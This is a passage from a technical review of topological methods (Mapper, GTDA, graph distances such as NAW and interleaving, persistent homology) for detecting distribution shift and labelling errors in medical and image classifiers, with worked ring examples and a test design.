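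Loughrey and colleagues report no false positives or negatives on three artificial examples, though they had to adjust the thresholds. They then analysed gene expression in 1,027 breast cancer patients. A graph they made by hand had a high-survival region of only three patients. They next tried 1,000 random filters of each of several types and ran the detector on each resulting graph. The best result was a group of 21 patients who had all survived, 20 of whom had oestrogen-receptor-positive tumours. A search through so many filters can find such a group by chance, and they leave overfitting to later work. Searching for the filter that best separates two hospitals would carry the same risk.

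### From a flagged region to a cause

An analyst who has found a region with too many target patients can begin by showing a radiologist a random sample of images from the region and a second sample from neighbouring nodes, without saying which is which. If the region has too few target patients, as at the top of the ring, the analyst can inspect the reference images instead and ask why patients like these no longer arrive.

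The next step is to compare the region with the records. If 27 of the 34 target patients in the node had their X-ray taken on a portable machine, but only 30% of all target patients did, the machine is a plausible cause, since about ten would be expected. The comparison has to stay within the target population, because comparing the node's target patients with reference patients would link the region to every difference between the hospitals, including irrelevant ones such as the address. If only the second hospital owns a portable machine, even a strong association can't show whether the difference comes from the machine or from the kind of patient who needs it. Imaging a few patients on both machines would help more than any graph. If the analyst tests scanner, site, age, sex and ward in turn, these tests need their own correction for multiple testing.

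Neither step establishes that the model makes more mistakes in the region. Testing this requires correct diagnoses for random samples of target patients inside and outside the region. If the model gets 9 of 30 wrong inside and 3 of 30 wrong outside, the error rate is three times as high inside, but Fisher's exact test gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence of a difference. With the same error rates and 100 patients in each sample, the p-value is below 0.001. A single node with 34 target patients can't supply a sample of that size, which is a practical reason to join nodes into regions first.

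### GTDA: estimating errors from the graph

When labels are expensive, we would like to know where errors are likely before collecting any. *Topological structure of complex predictions* (Liu, Dey and Gleich, 2022) proposes a method for this called graph-based topological data analysis (GTDA). It modifies Mapper by using the model's predictions as filters, one for each class, and by clustering on a nearest-neighbour graph instead of on distances.

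With many filters, ordinary Mapper covers the space of filter values with a grid of boxes. The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of classes, and most contain few points or none. GTDA avoids the grid by splitting the data repeatedly:

1. Join each input to its nearest neighbours in feature space (five in the image experiments).
2. Smooth the predicted probabilities over this neighbour graph, then rescale each class to run from 0 to 1.
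3. Take a connected group of inputs and find the class whose probability varies most within it. Cut that range into two halves with a small overlap, typically 1%.
4. Separate each half into its connected pieces. Split any piece with more than K inputs again, unless its predictions hardly vary.
5. When no piece needs splitting, merge very small pieces into a neighbour. Each piece is now a node, and two nodes get an edge if they share an input.
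6. Add edges that attach small isolated parts of the graph to their closest neighbours.

The smoothing in step 2 repeats the update

$$P^{(i+1)}=(1-\alpha)\,P+\alpha\,D^{-1}A\,P^{(i)}, \qquad P^{(0)}=P$$

for five or ten rounds. P is the table of predicted probabilities, A records which inputs are neighbours, and D⁻¹A replaces each input's row with the average of its neighbours' rows. With α = 0.5, each round mixes an input's original prediction equally with the current average around it.

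To estimate errors, Liu and colleagues first expand the finished graph back into single inputs. They keep a link between two neighbours only if some node contains both, and they add the links from step 6. Each training input gets a 1 for its true class, and every other entry is 0. They then spread these labels along the links with the same kind of update and rescale each input's scores to add up to 1. The estimated error of an input is 1 minus its score for the class that the model predicted.

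Take an unlabelled image that the model classifies as a cassette player. It has four links, three to training images of petrol pumps and one to a training image of a cassette player. After one round, its scores are 0.375 for petrol pump and 0.125 for cassette player, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25, so its estimated error is 0.75. This estimate does not use the model's confidence. On an artificial dataset of 1,000 points in three classes, the estimate separated errors from correct predictions with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.87 for the model's uncertainty.

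The cassette player example comes from the main image experiment. Liu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised classes from ImageNet. In the part of the graph where the model predicted petrol pumps, they found seven images labelled "cassette player" that actually showed cars. They suspect that the photographs came from sale listings that mentioned a cassette player among the car's features.

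They retrained the model 100 times to see whether the finding was stable. On average a model misclassified only 1.3 of the seven images, so a list of errors would have missed most of them. They then checked whether all or most of the seven lay close together in one part of the graph, with images of another class nearby. All seven did for 74 of the models, six did for another 22, and four or five did for the remaining four models. None of 10,000 random groups of seven images from one of the graphs met the criteria. The result shows that this group is easy to find again, but they wrote the criteria after seeing the group. The test also doesn't measure how many other labelling errors GTDA would find or miss.

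The test on chest X-rays is more informative because experts had checked some of the labels. ChestX-ray14 contains 112,120 images from 30,805 patients, with labels extracted automatically from written reports. Radiologists had reviewed 810 of the test images and found that 222 were wrongly labeled as normal or abnormal. Liu and colleagues flagged an image when GTDA's estimated error disagreed strongly with the error implied by the original label. They flagged 265 images, of which 138 were mislabeled, a precision of 52% and a recall of 62%. Choosing 265 images at random would have caught about 73 mislabeled ones. The AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.60 for a method based on the model's confidence.

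Flagging worked much better in some regions of the graph than in others. In the region with the most wrong labels, 14 of the 17 flagged images were real mistakes. The regions where every expert-checked label was correct still contained 33 flagged images in total.

GTDA also did better than ordinary Mapper on the Imagenette features. With ten intervals per class and DBSCAN clustering, Mapper produced ten large groups, one for each class, and did not reveal the mislabelled cars. It put about 28% of the images in tiny fragments or treated them as noise. The comparison is weak because it used only one hand-chosen Mapper setting, and GTDA also has eight parameters to set. On a graph of 39,747 Amazon products, Liu and colleagues found similar results when they moderately changed the two most important parameters, the size limit K and the overlap. They still set these values by inspecting the graphs,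 and they leave automatic selection as an open problem.

The method already puts labelled training data and unlabelled data on one graph, so the labels could easily come from the first hospital and the unlabelled inputs from the second. In the experiments, however, both came from the same source. After a concept shift, the labels spread to the second hospital's data would still follow the first hospital's definition of pneumonia, and GTDA would count the model as correct wherever it agreed with that definition.

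A new group of patients causes a different problem if it is large and has no link to any training image. No label can reach the group, so its scores are all zero and the rescaling divides zero by zero. Software should report that the group has no support in the training data, because filling in any number, high or low, would hide this.

### Text classifiers at Oak Ridge

Spannaus, Hanson and colleagues (2023), in *Topological Interpretability for Deep-Learning*, use Mapper to find the words associated with a classifier's correct decisions. The team, mostly at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, studied a network that predicts several characteristics of a tumour from cancer pathology reports, including which of 66 primary sites it came from. The training set had 236,519 reports, a tenth of which were set aside for validation.

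Each training report went through the network several times with dropout switched on, which disables a random half of the connections before the final layer, and the resulting scores were averaged. Mapper then grouped the reports by their feature vectors (reduced from 900 dimensions to 100), the model's scores and the true label. Because the true label is one of the filters, each node contains reports with only one label. Among nodes with the same label, some hold reports that the model classifies well and others hold reports that it classifies badly.

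To describe the good nodes, the authors selected those with more than 97% accuracy and collected their words. They ranked each word w by its average squared distance to its K nearest neighbours among all the words in reports with the same label:

$$\hat d^{\,2}(w)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert w-X_i(w)\rVert^2$$

Here the X_i(w) are the neighbours, and each word is a vector learned by the network. A small value means the word lies in a crowded part of the vocabulary for that label. The top words for breast cancer included "htn", an abbreviation for hypertension, which earlier studies had linked to the disease, but also "absent", "individual" and "obvious". A high rank means a word is typical of the reports the model gets right, whether or not the network uses it.

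The choice of K, the number of neighbours, affects which words explain a group. The paper repeats the analysis on four topics from 20 Newsgroups, a public collection of messages. With about 300 neighbours, the top words for the atheism group were mostly fragments of frequent posters' email addresses. With about 600, they were words such as "hatred" and "oppression". The first list may be more useful to someone worried about distribution shift, although the paper considers it hard to interpret. A classifier that recognised the topic by its regular contributors would fail when they left. Removing the addresses and measuring accuracy again would show whether the classifier relied on them.

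The graph of the newsgroup messages also had small pieces separate from the main group for their topic. These pieces contained messages on atheism or religion, topics that share much of their vocabulary, and the authors think these messages are likely to be misclassified.

Spannaus and colleagues also compared the stability of their explanations with that of LIME and SHAP, two common methods that explain a prediction by altering the input. They measured how much an explanation changes between similar documents, relative to the distance between the documents. On the pathology reports, the largest relative change was 0.0013 for their method, 0.02 for SHAP and 0.570 for LIME. On the newsgroups, it was 0.246 for their method, 0.902 for SHAP and 0.561 for LIME. They didn't test whether the highlighted words caused the predictions, so even a stable explanation could still be wrong.

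Because the method's filter uses true labels, at a new hospital it can only be applied to patients with a confirmed diagnosis. An analyst could use it after the node test, once they have labels for a sample from the flagged region.

### Evidence on two populations

A limited search of preprints found no study that built a Mapper graph from network features of both a reference and a target population and tested the mix of the two populations in its nodes. Such a study may exist, but no one appears to have measured the design's false-positive rate or power on real features. The studies by Liu, Spannaus and their colleagues explain errors within one dataset, and the hotspot study used no network features.

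*Fibres of Failure* (Carlsson, Carlsson and Vejdemo-Johansson, 2018) adds noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and builds a Mapper graph of the images with prediction error as the filter. Separate groups in the high-error part of the graph represent different ways for the model to fail, and are used to correct later predictions. The noise is a kind of distribution shift, but computing the error requires the true labels.

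In *Topological Feature Extraction and Visualization of Whole Slide Images*, Levy, Haudenschild and colleagues (2021) built a separate graph for each microscope slide from neural network features of small patches of tissue. They used 172 colon slides and 84 lymph node slides from 36 patients at one hospital. They weighted each edge by the overlap between its two nodes, measured invasion by the overlap between tumour and other tissue, and related this measure to cancer stage. The same weighting could show how much target patients mix with reference patients, but they did not make this comparison.

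Two further studies examined shifted data without Mapper. *Topological Uncertainty* (2021) used graphs of a network's activations. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) put ResNet-18 features of CIFAR-10 photographs and of texture images on one t-SNE plot, and found that the textures tended to mix into the photograph clusters. A pooled Mapper graph that uses t-SNE coordinates as its filter would start from the same distorted positions. Clustering the original feature vectors within each slice might separate the textures again, but this would need to be tested.

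## Measuring the distance between two Mapper graphs

An analyst cannot always put both populations on one graph, for example when privacy rules stop two hospitals from pooling patient data. Each hospital can still build its own Mapper graph from the same network's features, and the analyst can then measure the distance between the two graphs.

The nodes of the two graphs share no patients, and one graph may have more nodes than the other, so we cannot subtract one list of node sizes from the other. The graph also varies from sample to sample, even when the population stays the same. Suppose we draw twelve points at random, with replacement, from the twelve positions on the reference ring. The graph closes into a loop only if the draw hits every position, which happens about once in 18,600 attempts. With 120 draws, it closes more than 99.9% of the time. A distance between graphs must therefore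 include a way to match nodes, and its value means little without a baseline from repeated samples of one population.

### The Network Augmented Wasserstein distance

McCabe (2018), in *Mapper Comparison with Wasserstein Metrics*, proposed a distance for deciding when a Mapper graph no longer fits new data. He called it the Network Augmented Wasserstein (NAW) distance. It combines the shape of each graph with the position of its nodes in the original space:

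1. Give each node v a weight w(v), its number of points divided by the total over all nodes. Points that lie in two nodes count twice.
2. Choose a distance d_E between a node of one graph and a node of the other. McCabe suggests the Hausdorff distance. To compute it, find the nearest point in the other node for every point in either node, and take the largest of these distances.
3. Give each node an eccentricity, the weighted sum of its distances d to the other nodes in its connected component:

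$$s(v)=\sum_{u\in C(v)} w(u)\,d(v,u)$$

4. Find the cheapest way to turn the reference weights into the target weights:

$$\mathrm{NAW}=\min_T\ \frac12\sum_{i,j}\Big(|s(i)-s'(j)|+d_E(i,j)\Big)\,T_{ij}$$

T_ij is the weight moved from reference node i to target node j. The total weight leaving each reference node, or arriving at each target node, must equal that node's own weight. Weight from one reference node can go to several target nodes, so the graphs need not have the same number of nodes.

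Eccentricity reduces each node's position in the graph to one number, so comparing two graphs becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance is a fuller comparison that checks whether pairs of nodes that are close in one graph are matched to pairs that are close in the other. However, it requires a lot of computation, and the optimization may have several local solutions. It also fails when a graph has separate pieces, because the distance between them is infinite.

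In the ring example, applying the same Mapper settings as before to the nine target points gives four nodes, which form the path A′–C′–E′–F′. McCabe does not specify the distance d along a Mapper graph, so here d is the number of edges.

| Target node | Points | Weight | Eccentricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A′ | 150°, 180°, 210°, 240° | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| C′ | 240°, 270° | 1/6 | 1.17 |
| E′ | 270°, 300° | 1/6 | 1.17 |
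| F′ | 300°, 330°, 0°, 30° | 1/3 | 1.5 |

Every node of the reference loop has an eccentricity of 1.5. Node A, for instance, has two nodes one edge away and two nodes two edges away, each with two points, and F, with five points, is three edges away. Its eccentricity is therefore (2 + 2 + 4 + 4 + 15)/18 = 1.5. Only weight that moves into C′ or E′ changes eccentricity, and the change is 1/3. Those nodes hold a third of the target's weight, so the eccentricity part of the cost is 1/9 before averaging.

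The position part is much larger, at 0.695 with the Hausdorff distance. The weight of the two missing top nodes, B and D, must travel 1.73 or 1.93 to reach nodes that still exist. The NAW distance is (0.111 + 0.695)/2 = 0.40, and only 14% of it comes from the broken loop. The best transport plan also gives a hint about where the graph changed, since the weight that travels furthest comes from the part of the ring that disappeared.

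These proportions depend on the units of the feature space. Multiplying every feature vector and the linkage distance by ten makes the position part ten times larger but leaves the edge counts unchanged. An analyst who measures d by counting edges should first put the two parts on comparable scales, or else measure d along the graph in the units of the feature space.

Because the NAW distance includes position, it can detect a shift that doesn't change the Betti numbers. If the whole reference ring slides five units to the right, each node's eccentricity stays the same but its position changes by five, so the distance is 2.5.

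### Synthetic checks

McCabe tested the distance on points in the plane, arranged as either two interlocking crescents ("moons") or two concentric circles. He altered a reference graph in three ways for each property he wanted the distance to have, and compared NAW with a plain Wasserstein distance, which does the same transport using only positions.

| Property | Change to the reference graph | NAW | Plain Wasserstein |
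|---|---|---|---|
| Edges | Extra edges within each moon | 0.236 | 0.226 |
| Edges | One edge joining the near ends of the moons | 0.988 | 0.055 |
| Edges | One edge joining the far ends | 1.994 | 0.220 |
| Position | Inner circle moved right | 0.177 | 0.355 |
| Position | Inner circle moved left | 0.177 | 0.355 |
| Position | Inner circle moved outside the outer one | 0.507 | 1.015 |
| Resolution | Half as many intervals | 0.417 | 0.643 |
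| Resolution | Twice as many intervals | 0.187 | 0.327 |
| Resolution | One interval | 0.994 | 1.418 |
| Density | Outer circle's points gathered at one place on it | 0.172 | 0.200 |
| Density | The same points moved to the inner circle | 0.191 | 0.153 |
| Density | The same points moved to a new node in the centre | 0.211 | 0.150 |

NAW's advantage is clearest in the edge results. Joining the two moons changes the graph's structure but moves hardly any points, so the plain Wasserstein distance barely changes. When the inner circle moves, NAW is half the plain distance. Three measures that use only nodes and edges gave exactly zero for all three moves.

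McCabe writes that NAW treats an expansion as a much larger change than a contraction, but in his resolution results, halving the number of intervals gives more than twice the distance that doubling it does. Changing a setting on the same data produces distances as large as some real changes do, so both populations need the same settings. In the density results, the distances rank the changes in the order he wanted, but they range only from 0.172 to 0.211. He doesn't report how much the distances between these graphs vary under resampling, so we can't tell whether differences this small would show up in new samples.

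### A missing class in Fashion-MNIST

McCabe's experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing photographs in ten classes, comes closest to a test for distribution shift. He left out one class, drew a sample of size n with replacement from the other nine, and then drew 100 more samples of the same size. He built a Mapper graph from each sample. He found the medoid, the graph with the smallest total distance to the others, and used the other graphs' distances from it as the baseline. He then drew ten samples from all ten classes and measured how far their graphs were from the medoid.

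When the restored class was trousers, all ten samples were clear outliers. Most of the other classes are clothes for the upper body, so trousers formed a new connected component. When the class was jackets (presumably the dataset's "coat" class), the samples were towards the high end of the baseline, but several were not clear outliers.

The jacket result shows how an unstable graph can hide a shift. The upper-body clothes formed a loop held together by a weak connection. In some baseline samples the connection broke, which put those graphs far from the medoid and widened the range of baseline distances. Adding jackets strengthened the loop, so it broke less often. The test detects shifts by their unusually large distances, but this shift made the graph more stable.

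McCabe describes no neural network representation, so the input was presumably raw pixels. He doesn't report n, the filter, the metric, the false-positive rate or the power for this experiment. He also didn't run an ordinary two-sample test on the same samples. But the experiment shows that a graph distance can detect a whole new class making up about a tenth of the data, at least when that class is very different from the rest, whereas a new scanner would usually cause a subtler change.

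He also used the distance to classify protein graphs unrelated to Mapper. A classifier based on NAW reached 70.83% accuracy on the ENZYMES benchmark, against 66.3% for one based on the fused Gromov-Wasserstein distance. The two classifiers did about equally well on PROTEINS, with 75.65% for NAW and 76.0% for fused Gromov-Wasserstein.

### Comparing graphs without a shared space

NAW requires both populations to be in the same feature space. The ordinary Gromov-Wasserstein distance also works across different feature spaces, because it compares only the distances within each graph. Computing it means finding a transport plan that matches pairs of nodes in one graph with pairs about equally far apart in the other.

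Oulhaj, Carrière and Michel (2025), in *Gromov-Wasserstein bound between Reeb and Mapper graphs*, give this approach a statistical basis. They weight the nodes by their share of the data and prove that the expected distance between a Mapper graph and its Reeb graph shrinks as the sample size n grows. For suitable settings, and for points on a smooth d-dimensional surface, their bound is of order

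$$n^{-\nu/(d+\alpha)},\qquad \nu=\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{d}{p(d+1)}\right\}$$

where α is any positive number and p is the power to which the distance raises each transport cost. With p = 1 this is roughly n to the power −1/(2d). Halving the bound takes about 16 times as much data in two dimensions and about a million times as much in ten. The true distance may shrink faster than the bound, but the result gives no assurance that sampling noise will be small when feature vectors vary in many directions.

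*Comparing Mapper Graphs of Artificial Neuron Activations* (Zhou, Jenne and colleagues, 2023) applies a related distance to network features. Purvine and colleagues had compared Mapper graphs of ResNet-18's layers by eye, and this paper measures the difference between them. It uses the same images, with one feature vector per image at each of 16 layers. For layer 16, the filter was again the L2 norm, with 40 intervals, 20% overlap and DBSCAN clustering.

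Zhou and colleagues match individual inputs as well as nodes. Let ω(x, y) be 1 if input x belongs to node y and 0 otherwise. The distance uses two transport plans, π for inputs and ξ for nodes:

$$d^2=\min_{\pi,\,\xi}\ \sum_{x,y,x',y'}\big(\omega(x,y)-\omega'(x',y')\big)^2\,\pi(x,x')\,\xi(y,y')$$

The distance is small if inputs that share a node in one graph are matched with inputs that share a node in the other. Another version sets ω to 0 when the input belongs to the node. Otherwise, ω is the length of the shortest path to that node from any node that contains the input. An edge is shorter when the two nodes it joins share more inputs.

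When both graphs contain the same images, as they do for two layers of one network, the analyst knows how the inputs match and only has to find ξ. Two hospitals have different patients, so the analyst has to find both π and ξ. With 50,000 patients in each population, π alone has 2.5 billion entries. The search can also stop at a poor solution. Zhou and colleagues ran it from 20 random starting points on a small example. The best result was 0.1079 and the second best was 0.1372, 27% higher, with a different matching of the nodes. In a shift test, this variation would add to the sampling noise.

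The distance also ignores position, so sliding the ring five units would give a distance of zero. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues compared network features across layers using only one population. McCabe compared populations but did not describe network features.

### The interleaving distance

Another family of distances measures how much one would have to blur two graphs along the filter before they matched. Divide the filter axis into cells of equal width. For any stretch S of the axis, let F(S) be the set of separate pieces that the first graph has over S, let G(S) be the same for the second graph, and let Sⁿ be S widened by n cells at each end. An n-interleaving consists of two families of maps,

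$$\varphi_S: F(S)\to G(S^n),\qquad \psi_S: G(S)\to F(S^n)$$

which send each piece of one graph to a piece of the other over a wider stretch. The maps for different stretches have to agree with one another. A round trip from F to G and back must also take each piece over S to the piece over S²ⁿ that contains it, and the same must hold for a trip that starts in G. The interleaving distance is the smallest n for which such maps exist.

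In this example, the six nodes of the reference loop are at heights 0, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the four nodes of the target path are at heights 0, 1, 2 and 3. No interleaving exists for n = 0, because the loop has two pieces over the middle cell and the path has only one. For n = 1, a round trip widens the middle cell by two cells at each end. The widened stretch covers the whole loop, which is connected, so the top and bottom arcs no longer have to stay separate. The distance is therefore 1.

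This number depends only on the graph and its filter values, not on how many patients each node holds, so it cannot detect a label shift that leaves the graph unchanged.

Finding the maps is the hard part. With n = 0 the question is whether the two graphs are identical apart from the names of their nodes, a well-known hard problem in itself, and computing the distance in general is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every input. Chambers, Munch and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Interleaving Distance for Mapper Graphs with a Loss Function*, therefore settle for an upper bound. They start with any maps φ and ψ, which they call an assignment, and compute a loss L that measures how badly the maps break the conditions. They prove that

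$$d_I(F,G)\le n+L(\varphi,\psi)$$

and that a computer can find L in polynomial time. The bound is only as good as the assignment, and a bad one can make two similar graphs look far apart.

In *Towards an Optimal Bound for the Interleaving Distance on Mapper Graphs*, Chambers, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) search for a good assignment automatically. They write each map as a matrix of zeros and ones, which turns the conditions into matrix products, and use an integer linear program to find the assignment with the smallest loss for a given n. Their Python package, ceREEBerus, is the first public code for bounding this distance. The method doesn't guarantee the best bound, but it gave the correct distance in every experiment where they knew the true value. They also report that the bounds were useful for classifying Mapper graphs from simulated and benchmark datasets. Classification is easier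 than shift detection in one respect, because labelled examples show which differences matter.

### Proposals from August 2026

Two recent papers keep more information about each node than a plain graph does. *A Probabilistic Interpretation of the Ball Mapper Graph* (Manzanares and Bulauan, 2026) uses Ball Mapper, a Mapper variant without a filter. Ball Mapper covers the data with balls of equal radius around selected points, called landmarks, and joins two balls when they share a point. The paper gives each data point one unit of weight and splits it among the balls that contain the point, either equally or with more for the nearer landmarks. Averaging these shares over all points gives node weights that add up to 1 without counting any point twice. The shares also give an overlap matrix Q, whose entry for balls i and j is the average over all points of the product of a point's shares in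 i and j.

If both populations use the same balls, the analyst can subtract the node weights directly. With equal sharing, the ring's Mapper nodes B and D each have a weight of 1/12 in the reference and 0 in the target, and the absolute differences over all six nodes sum to 1/3. If the balls are chosen separately for each population, the analyst needs a transport distance instead, and the paper formulates Wasserstein and fused Gromov-Wasserstein versions.

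Manzanares and Bulauan also prove that node weights on fixed balls are fairly stable. If no point moves by more than η, then

$$\lVert \nu-\nu'\rVert_1\le L\eta+2b_\eta$$

where ν and ν′ are the weights before and after the move, L limits how quickly a point's shares can change, and b_η is the fraction of points within η of the edge of a ball. This covers small movements of the same points, such as those from slight image noise, but not the replacement of one sample of patients by another. If the algorithm chooses the balls again, the landmarks can move too, and the paper offers only a principle for that case, without a theorem. It leaves validation on real data to later work.

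Babus and Nasrin (2026), in *Structured Learning on Mapper Representations*, define a distance with three parts:

$$D=\alpha\,d_{\text{loc}}+\beta\,d_{\text{ov}}+\gamma\,d_{\text{rel}}$$

The parts compare the contents of the nodes, the overlaps between them and the connections in the graph. The paper also proposes kernels, which score how similar two graphs are using features such as cluster sizes, the number of branches and β₁. An analyst could use such a kernel to compute an MMD between many reference graphs and many target graphs, treating each graph as one data point, though Babus and Nasrin did not try this.

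On wearable-sensor recordings of human activity, Mapper graphs built with similar numbers of intervals and similar overlap were usually close under this distance, while graphs with only seven intervals were farther from those with more. With equal weights, the three parts of the distance averaged 0.21, 0.31 and 0.47, with the largest part, graph connections, contributing nearly half of the typical distance. All the graphs came from the same recordings and differed only in Mapper's settings, so the experiment did not test the distance on a population shift.

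### Turning a distance into a test

A hospital that wants to use one of these distances needs a threshold for raising an alarm. McCabe's procedure is a good start, but McCabe chose the medoid from the same 100 samples that formed the baseline. A medoid is by definition close to the samples it was chosen from, so a new reference sample would tend to lie slightly further away, and a real hospital would get too many alarms.

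The other problem is drawing with replacement. If a hospital has n reference patients and draws samples of size n, any two samples have about 40% of those patients in common, but the target sample has none of them. So even without a shift, the target's graph will tend to be further from the medoid than the baseline graphs are. This mattered less in McCabe's experiment, where most of the images in the new samples came from the same pool as the baseline.

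Separate groups of reference patients avoid both problems:

1. Fix the distance and all the Mapper settings before looking at the target.
2. Divide held-out reference patients into groups with no patients in common, each the same size as the target sample.
3. Build a graph for every group. Use some of the groups to choose a central graph, and set those groups aside.
4. Measure the distance from the central graph to each of the K remaining graphs and to the target graph.
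5. Compute the p-value as in a permutation test, with the K reference distances in place of the shuffled values.

With K = 99, the test reports a shift at the 5% level if at most four reference distances equal or exceed the target's. K must be at least 19 to test at that level. With 500 patients in each group, 19 groups and a single central group require 10,000 reference patients.

The groups must match the target in size because smaller samples produce more fragmented graphs. For example, if we keep only every second point of the reference ring, neighbouring points are 1 apart, which is more than the linkage distance of 0.6. The loop then breaks into six pieces, although the population is the same. Comparing a small target sample with a large reference sample could therefore produce an alarm every time.

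If reference data are scarce and the hospitals can share feature vectors, a permutation test uses the data more efficiently. The analyst pools both samples and shuffles the population labels as before, but must rebuild both graphs after each shuffle. With 999 shuffles, the test requires 1,998 new graphs and 999 new distances. If the method needs 20 random starts for each distance, it must run nearly 20,000 searches. Every shuffle must use the same number of starts as the original comparison.

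Both tests can use an approximate distance, such as an upper bound on the interleaving distance or the best of several local solutions, provided the analyst computes it the same way every time. A loose bound reduces power but doesn't increase the false-positive rate. The interleaving distance also takes only whole-number values, which is a drawback because ties count against reporting a shift. If many reference graphs are at distance 1 or 2 from the central graph, a target at distance 2 will tie with some of them.

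Monthly monitoring needs a stricter threshold. Twelve independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm in 46% of years without a shift. The Bonferroni correction lowers the level for each month to 0.42%, which requires at least 239 baseline graphs. With 500 patients in each graph, the baseline would need almost 120,000 reference patients. Most hospitals would therefore have to use smaller groups, test less often or choose the permutation test.

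## Scores from persistent homology and activation graphs

Persistent homology needs only the distances between feature vectors, whereas Mapper needs a filter, a cover and a clustering rule. Persistent homology tries every distance as the threshold for counting two points as close, and records the range of thresholds over which each component or loop exists. An analyst can then reduce this record to a score and compare the scores of two populations.

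### Growing the distance

The Vietoris–Rips complex is built on the feature vectors, which start as separate points, using a distance ε that grows from zero. At each ε, the complex has an edge between any two points at most ε apart, a filled triangle for any three points that are all within ε of one another, and a solid tetrahedron for any four. As ε grows, the complex only gains pieces. Each new edge either merges two components into one or closes a loop, and a loop vanishes once filled triangles cover it.

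At ε = 0 the reference ring has twelve components. At ε = 0.518, the distance between neighbours, twelve edges appear, merging the components into one and forming a loop. The hole stays open until ε = 1.732, when points 120° apart become connected and the triangle between the points at 30°, 150° and 270° covers the centre. The loop's lifetime is therefore 1.732 − 0.518 = 1.214.

In the target, eight components vanish at 0.518 and leave an open chain. The edge across the gap is 1.732 long, so it appears at the same time as the triangle that fills the hole, and the target never has a loop. The target did briefly have a loop with discs around the points, because three discs that overlap in pairs can still leave a hole between them. The Rips complex instead fills a triangle as soon as its three edges exist. Researchers often prefer it because they can build it from pairwise distances alone.

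The number of possible triangles grows quickly with sample size, from 551,300 for 150 points to about 166 million for 1,000, so analysts usually work with small samples and look only for components and loops.

### The persistence diagram and its summaries

Feature i appears at distance bᵢ, its birth, and vanishes at distance dᵢ, its death. The persistence diagram plots each feature as the point (bᵢ, dᵢ), with separate diagrams for components and loops. Features with short lifetimes lie near the diagonal, where birth equals death, and analysts often treat them as noise. The reference ring's loop diagram has a single point at (0.518, 1.732), and the target's is empty.

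The bottleneck distance compares two diagrams by pairing their points. A point without a partner can go to the nearest place on the diagonal, at a cost of half its lifetime. The distance is the largest single move in the best pairing:

$$d_B(D,D')=\min_\gamma\ \max_{p}\ \lVert p-\gamma(p)\rVert_\infty$$

Here γ is a pairing of the two diagrams, including their diagonals, and the norm is the larger of the changes in birth and death. For the two rings, γ has to pair the only loop with the diagonal, so the distance is 1.214/2 = 0.607. Losing ten such loops would give the same distance, because the distance depends only on the largest move.

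Other summaries turn one diagram into a number or a curve. Total persistence adds up the lifetimes:

$$\text{total persistence}=\sum_i (d_i-b_i)$$

For components, this total is the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of edges that connects all the points. *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) uses the totals for components and loops as a baseline and treats a large component total as a sign of a fragmented class.

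Persistence entropy measures how evenly the lifetimes are spread. With pᵢ as the share of total persistence that belongs to feature i,

$$E=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The entropy is zero when there is one feature and largest when all lifetimes are equal. It doesn't change if every lifetime doubles. The reference ring has one loop, so its entropy is 0. The target's diagram is empty, so the formula gives it no value, and a program that returned 0 for an empty diagram would report no difference between the reference and the target.

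The first persistence landscape draws a tent over each lifetime and keeps the highest tent at every distance t:

$$\lambda_1(t)=\max_i\ \max\big(0,\ \min(t-b_i,\ d_i-t)\big)$$

The reference ring gives one tent, with a height of 0.607 at t = 1.125. The landscape of the target is flat.

| Summary | Reference ring | Target ring |
|---|---|---|
| Total persistence of components | 5.69 | 4.14 |
| Average lifetime of components | 0.518 | 0.518 |
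| Total persistence of loops | 1.214 | 0 |
| Entropy of loops | 0 | undefined |
| Height of the first landscape of loops | 0.607 | 0 |

The component rows leave out the one component that never vanishes.

Total persistence and the first landscape respond to different changes. Twenty loops that all last from 0.5 to 0.6 have the same first landscape as one such loop, but twenty times the total persistence. Choosing between the two scores can determine whether a detector works. In one simulated attack on a stream of embeddings, Kaleche (2026), in *How fine a change can moments see?*, found that total persistence detected 75% of the shifts at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the first landscape detected none. A statistic that needs much less computation did at least as well as total persistence.

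### Stability and outliers

The stability theorem limits how much a diagram can change when the points move. For two point clouds X and Y,

$$d_B(D_X,D_Y)\le 2\,d_H(X,Y)$$

where d_H is the Hausdorff distance. (The full theorem uses the Gromov–Hausdorff distance, which ignores position and is never larger.) Suppose noise moves every point of the reference ring by at most 0.05. The birth and death of the loop can then each change by at most 0.1, so its lifetime stays above 1.

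The theorem gives little protection against outliers, because the Hausdorff distance depends on the point farthest from the other set, not on how many points moved. Suppose there are ten patients at each of the twelve positions, and one more is added at the centre of the ring, at distance 1 from all the others. At ε = 1 the new point connects to all of them, and the triangles around it fill the hole. The loop's lifetime falls from 1.214 to 0.482. The bottleneck distance from the original diagram is 0.607, the same as between the reference and the target, so one outlier among 121 patients changes the loop diagram as much as losing a quarter of the positions. The same outlier would barely change an MMD.

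The theorem also limits only how much any single feature can change. If 1,000 points each move by at most 0.05, every component's lifetime can change by up to 0.1, so the bound allows their total to change by almost 100. Although similar clouds have similar diagrams, distant clouds can have identical ones. For example, sliding the ring five units to the right leaves its diagram unchanged.

Sensitivity to isolated points can help when the aim is to find them. *HOLE* treats an input's joining the rest of the cloud very late as a possible sign that the network has not learned to represent it well.

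### Familiar and unfamiliar images

Datta, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Out-of-Distribution Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, computed these summaries on features from trained image classifiers. Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) had observed that a well-trained network simplifies the shape of its training data from layer to layer, until each class forms one connected piece without holes. Datta, Hennig and colleagues therefore expected new images of the same kind to simplify in the same way and unfamiliar images not to.

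They trained two ResNet18 networks, one on the handwritten digits of MNIST and one on the photographs of CIFAR-10. They took unfamiliar inputs for the first network from EMNIST, which extends MNIST to letters, and for the second from CIFAR-100, which contains photographs in 100 classes. The representation was the 512-dimensional layer just before the class scores.

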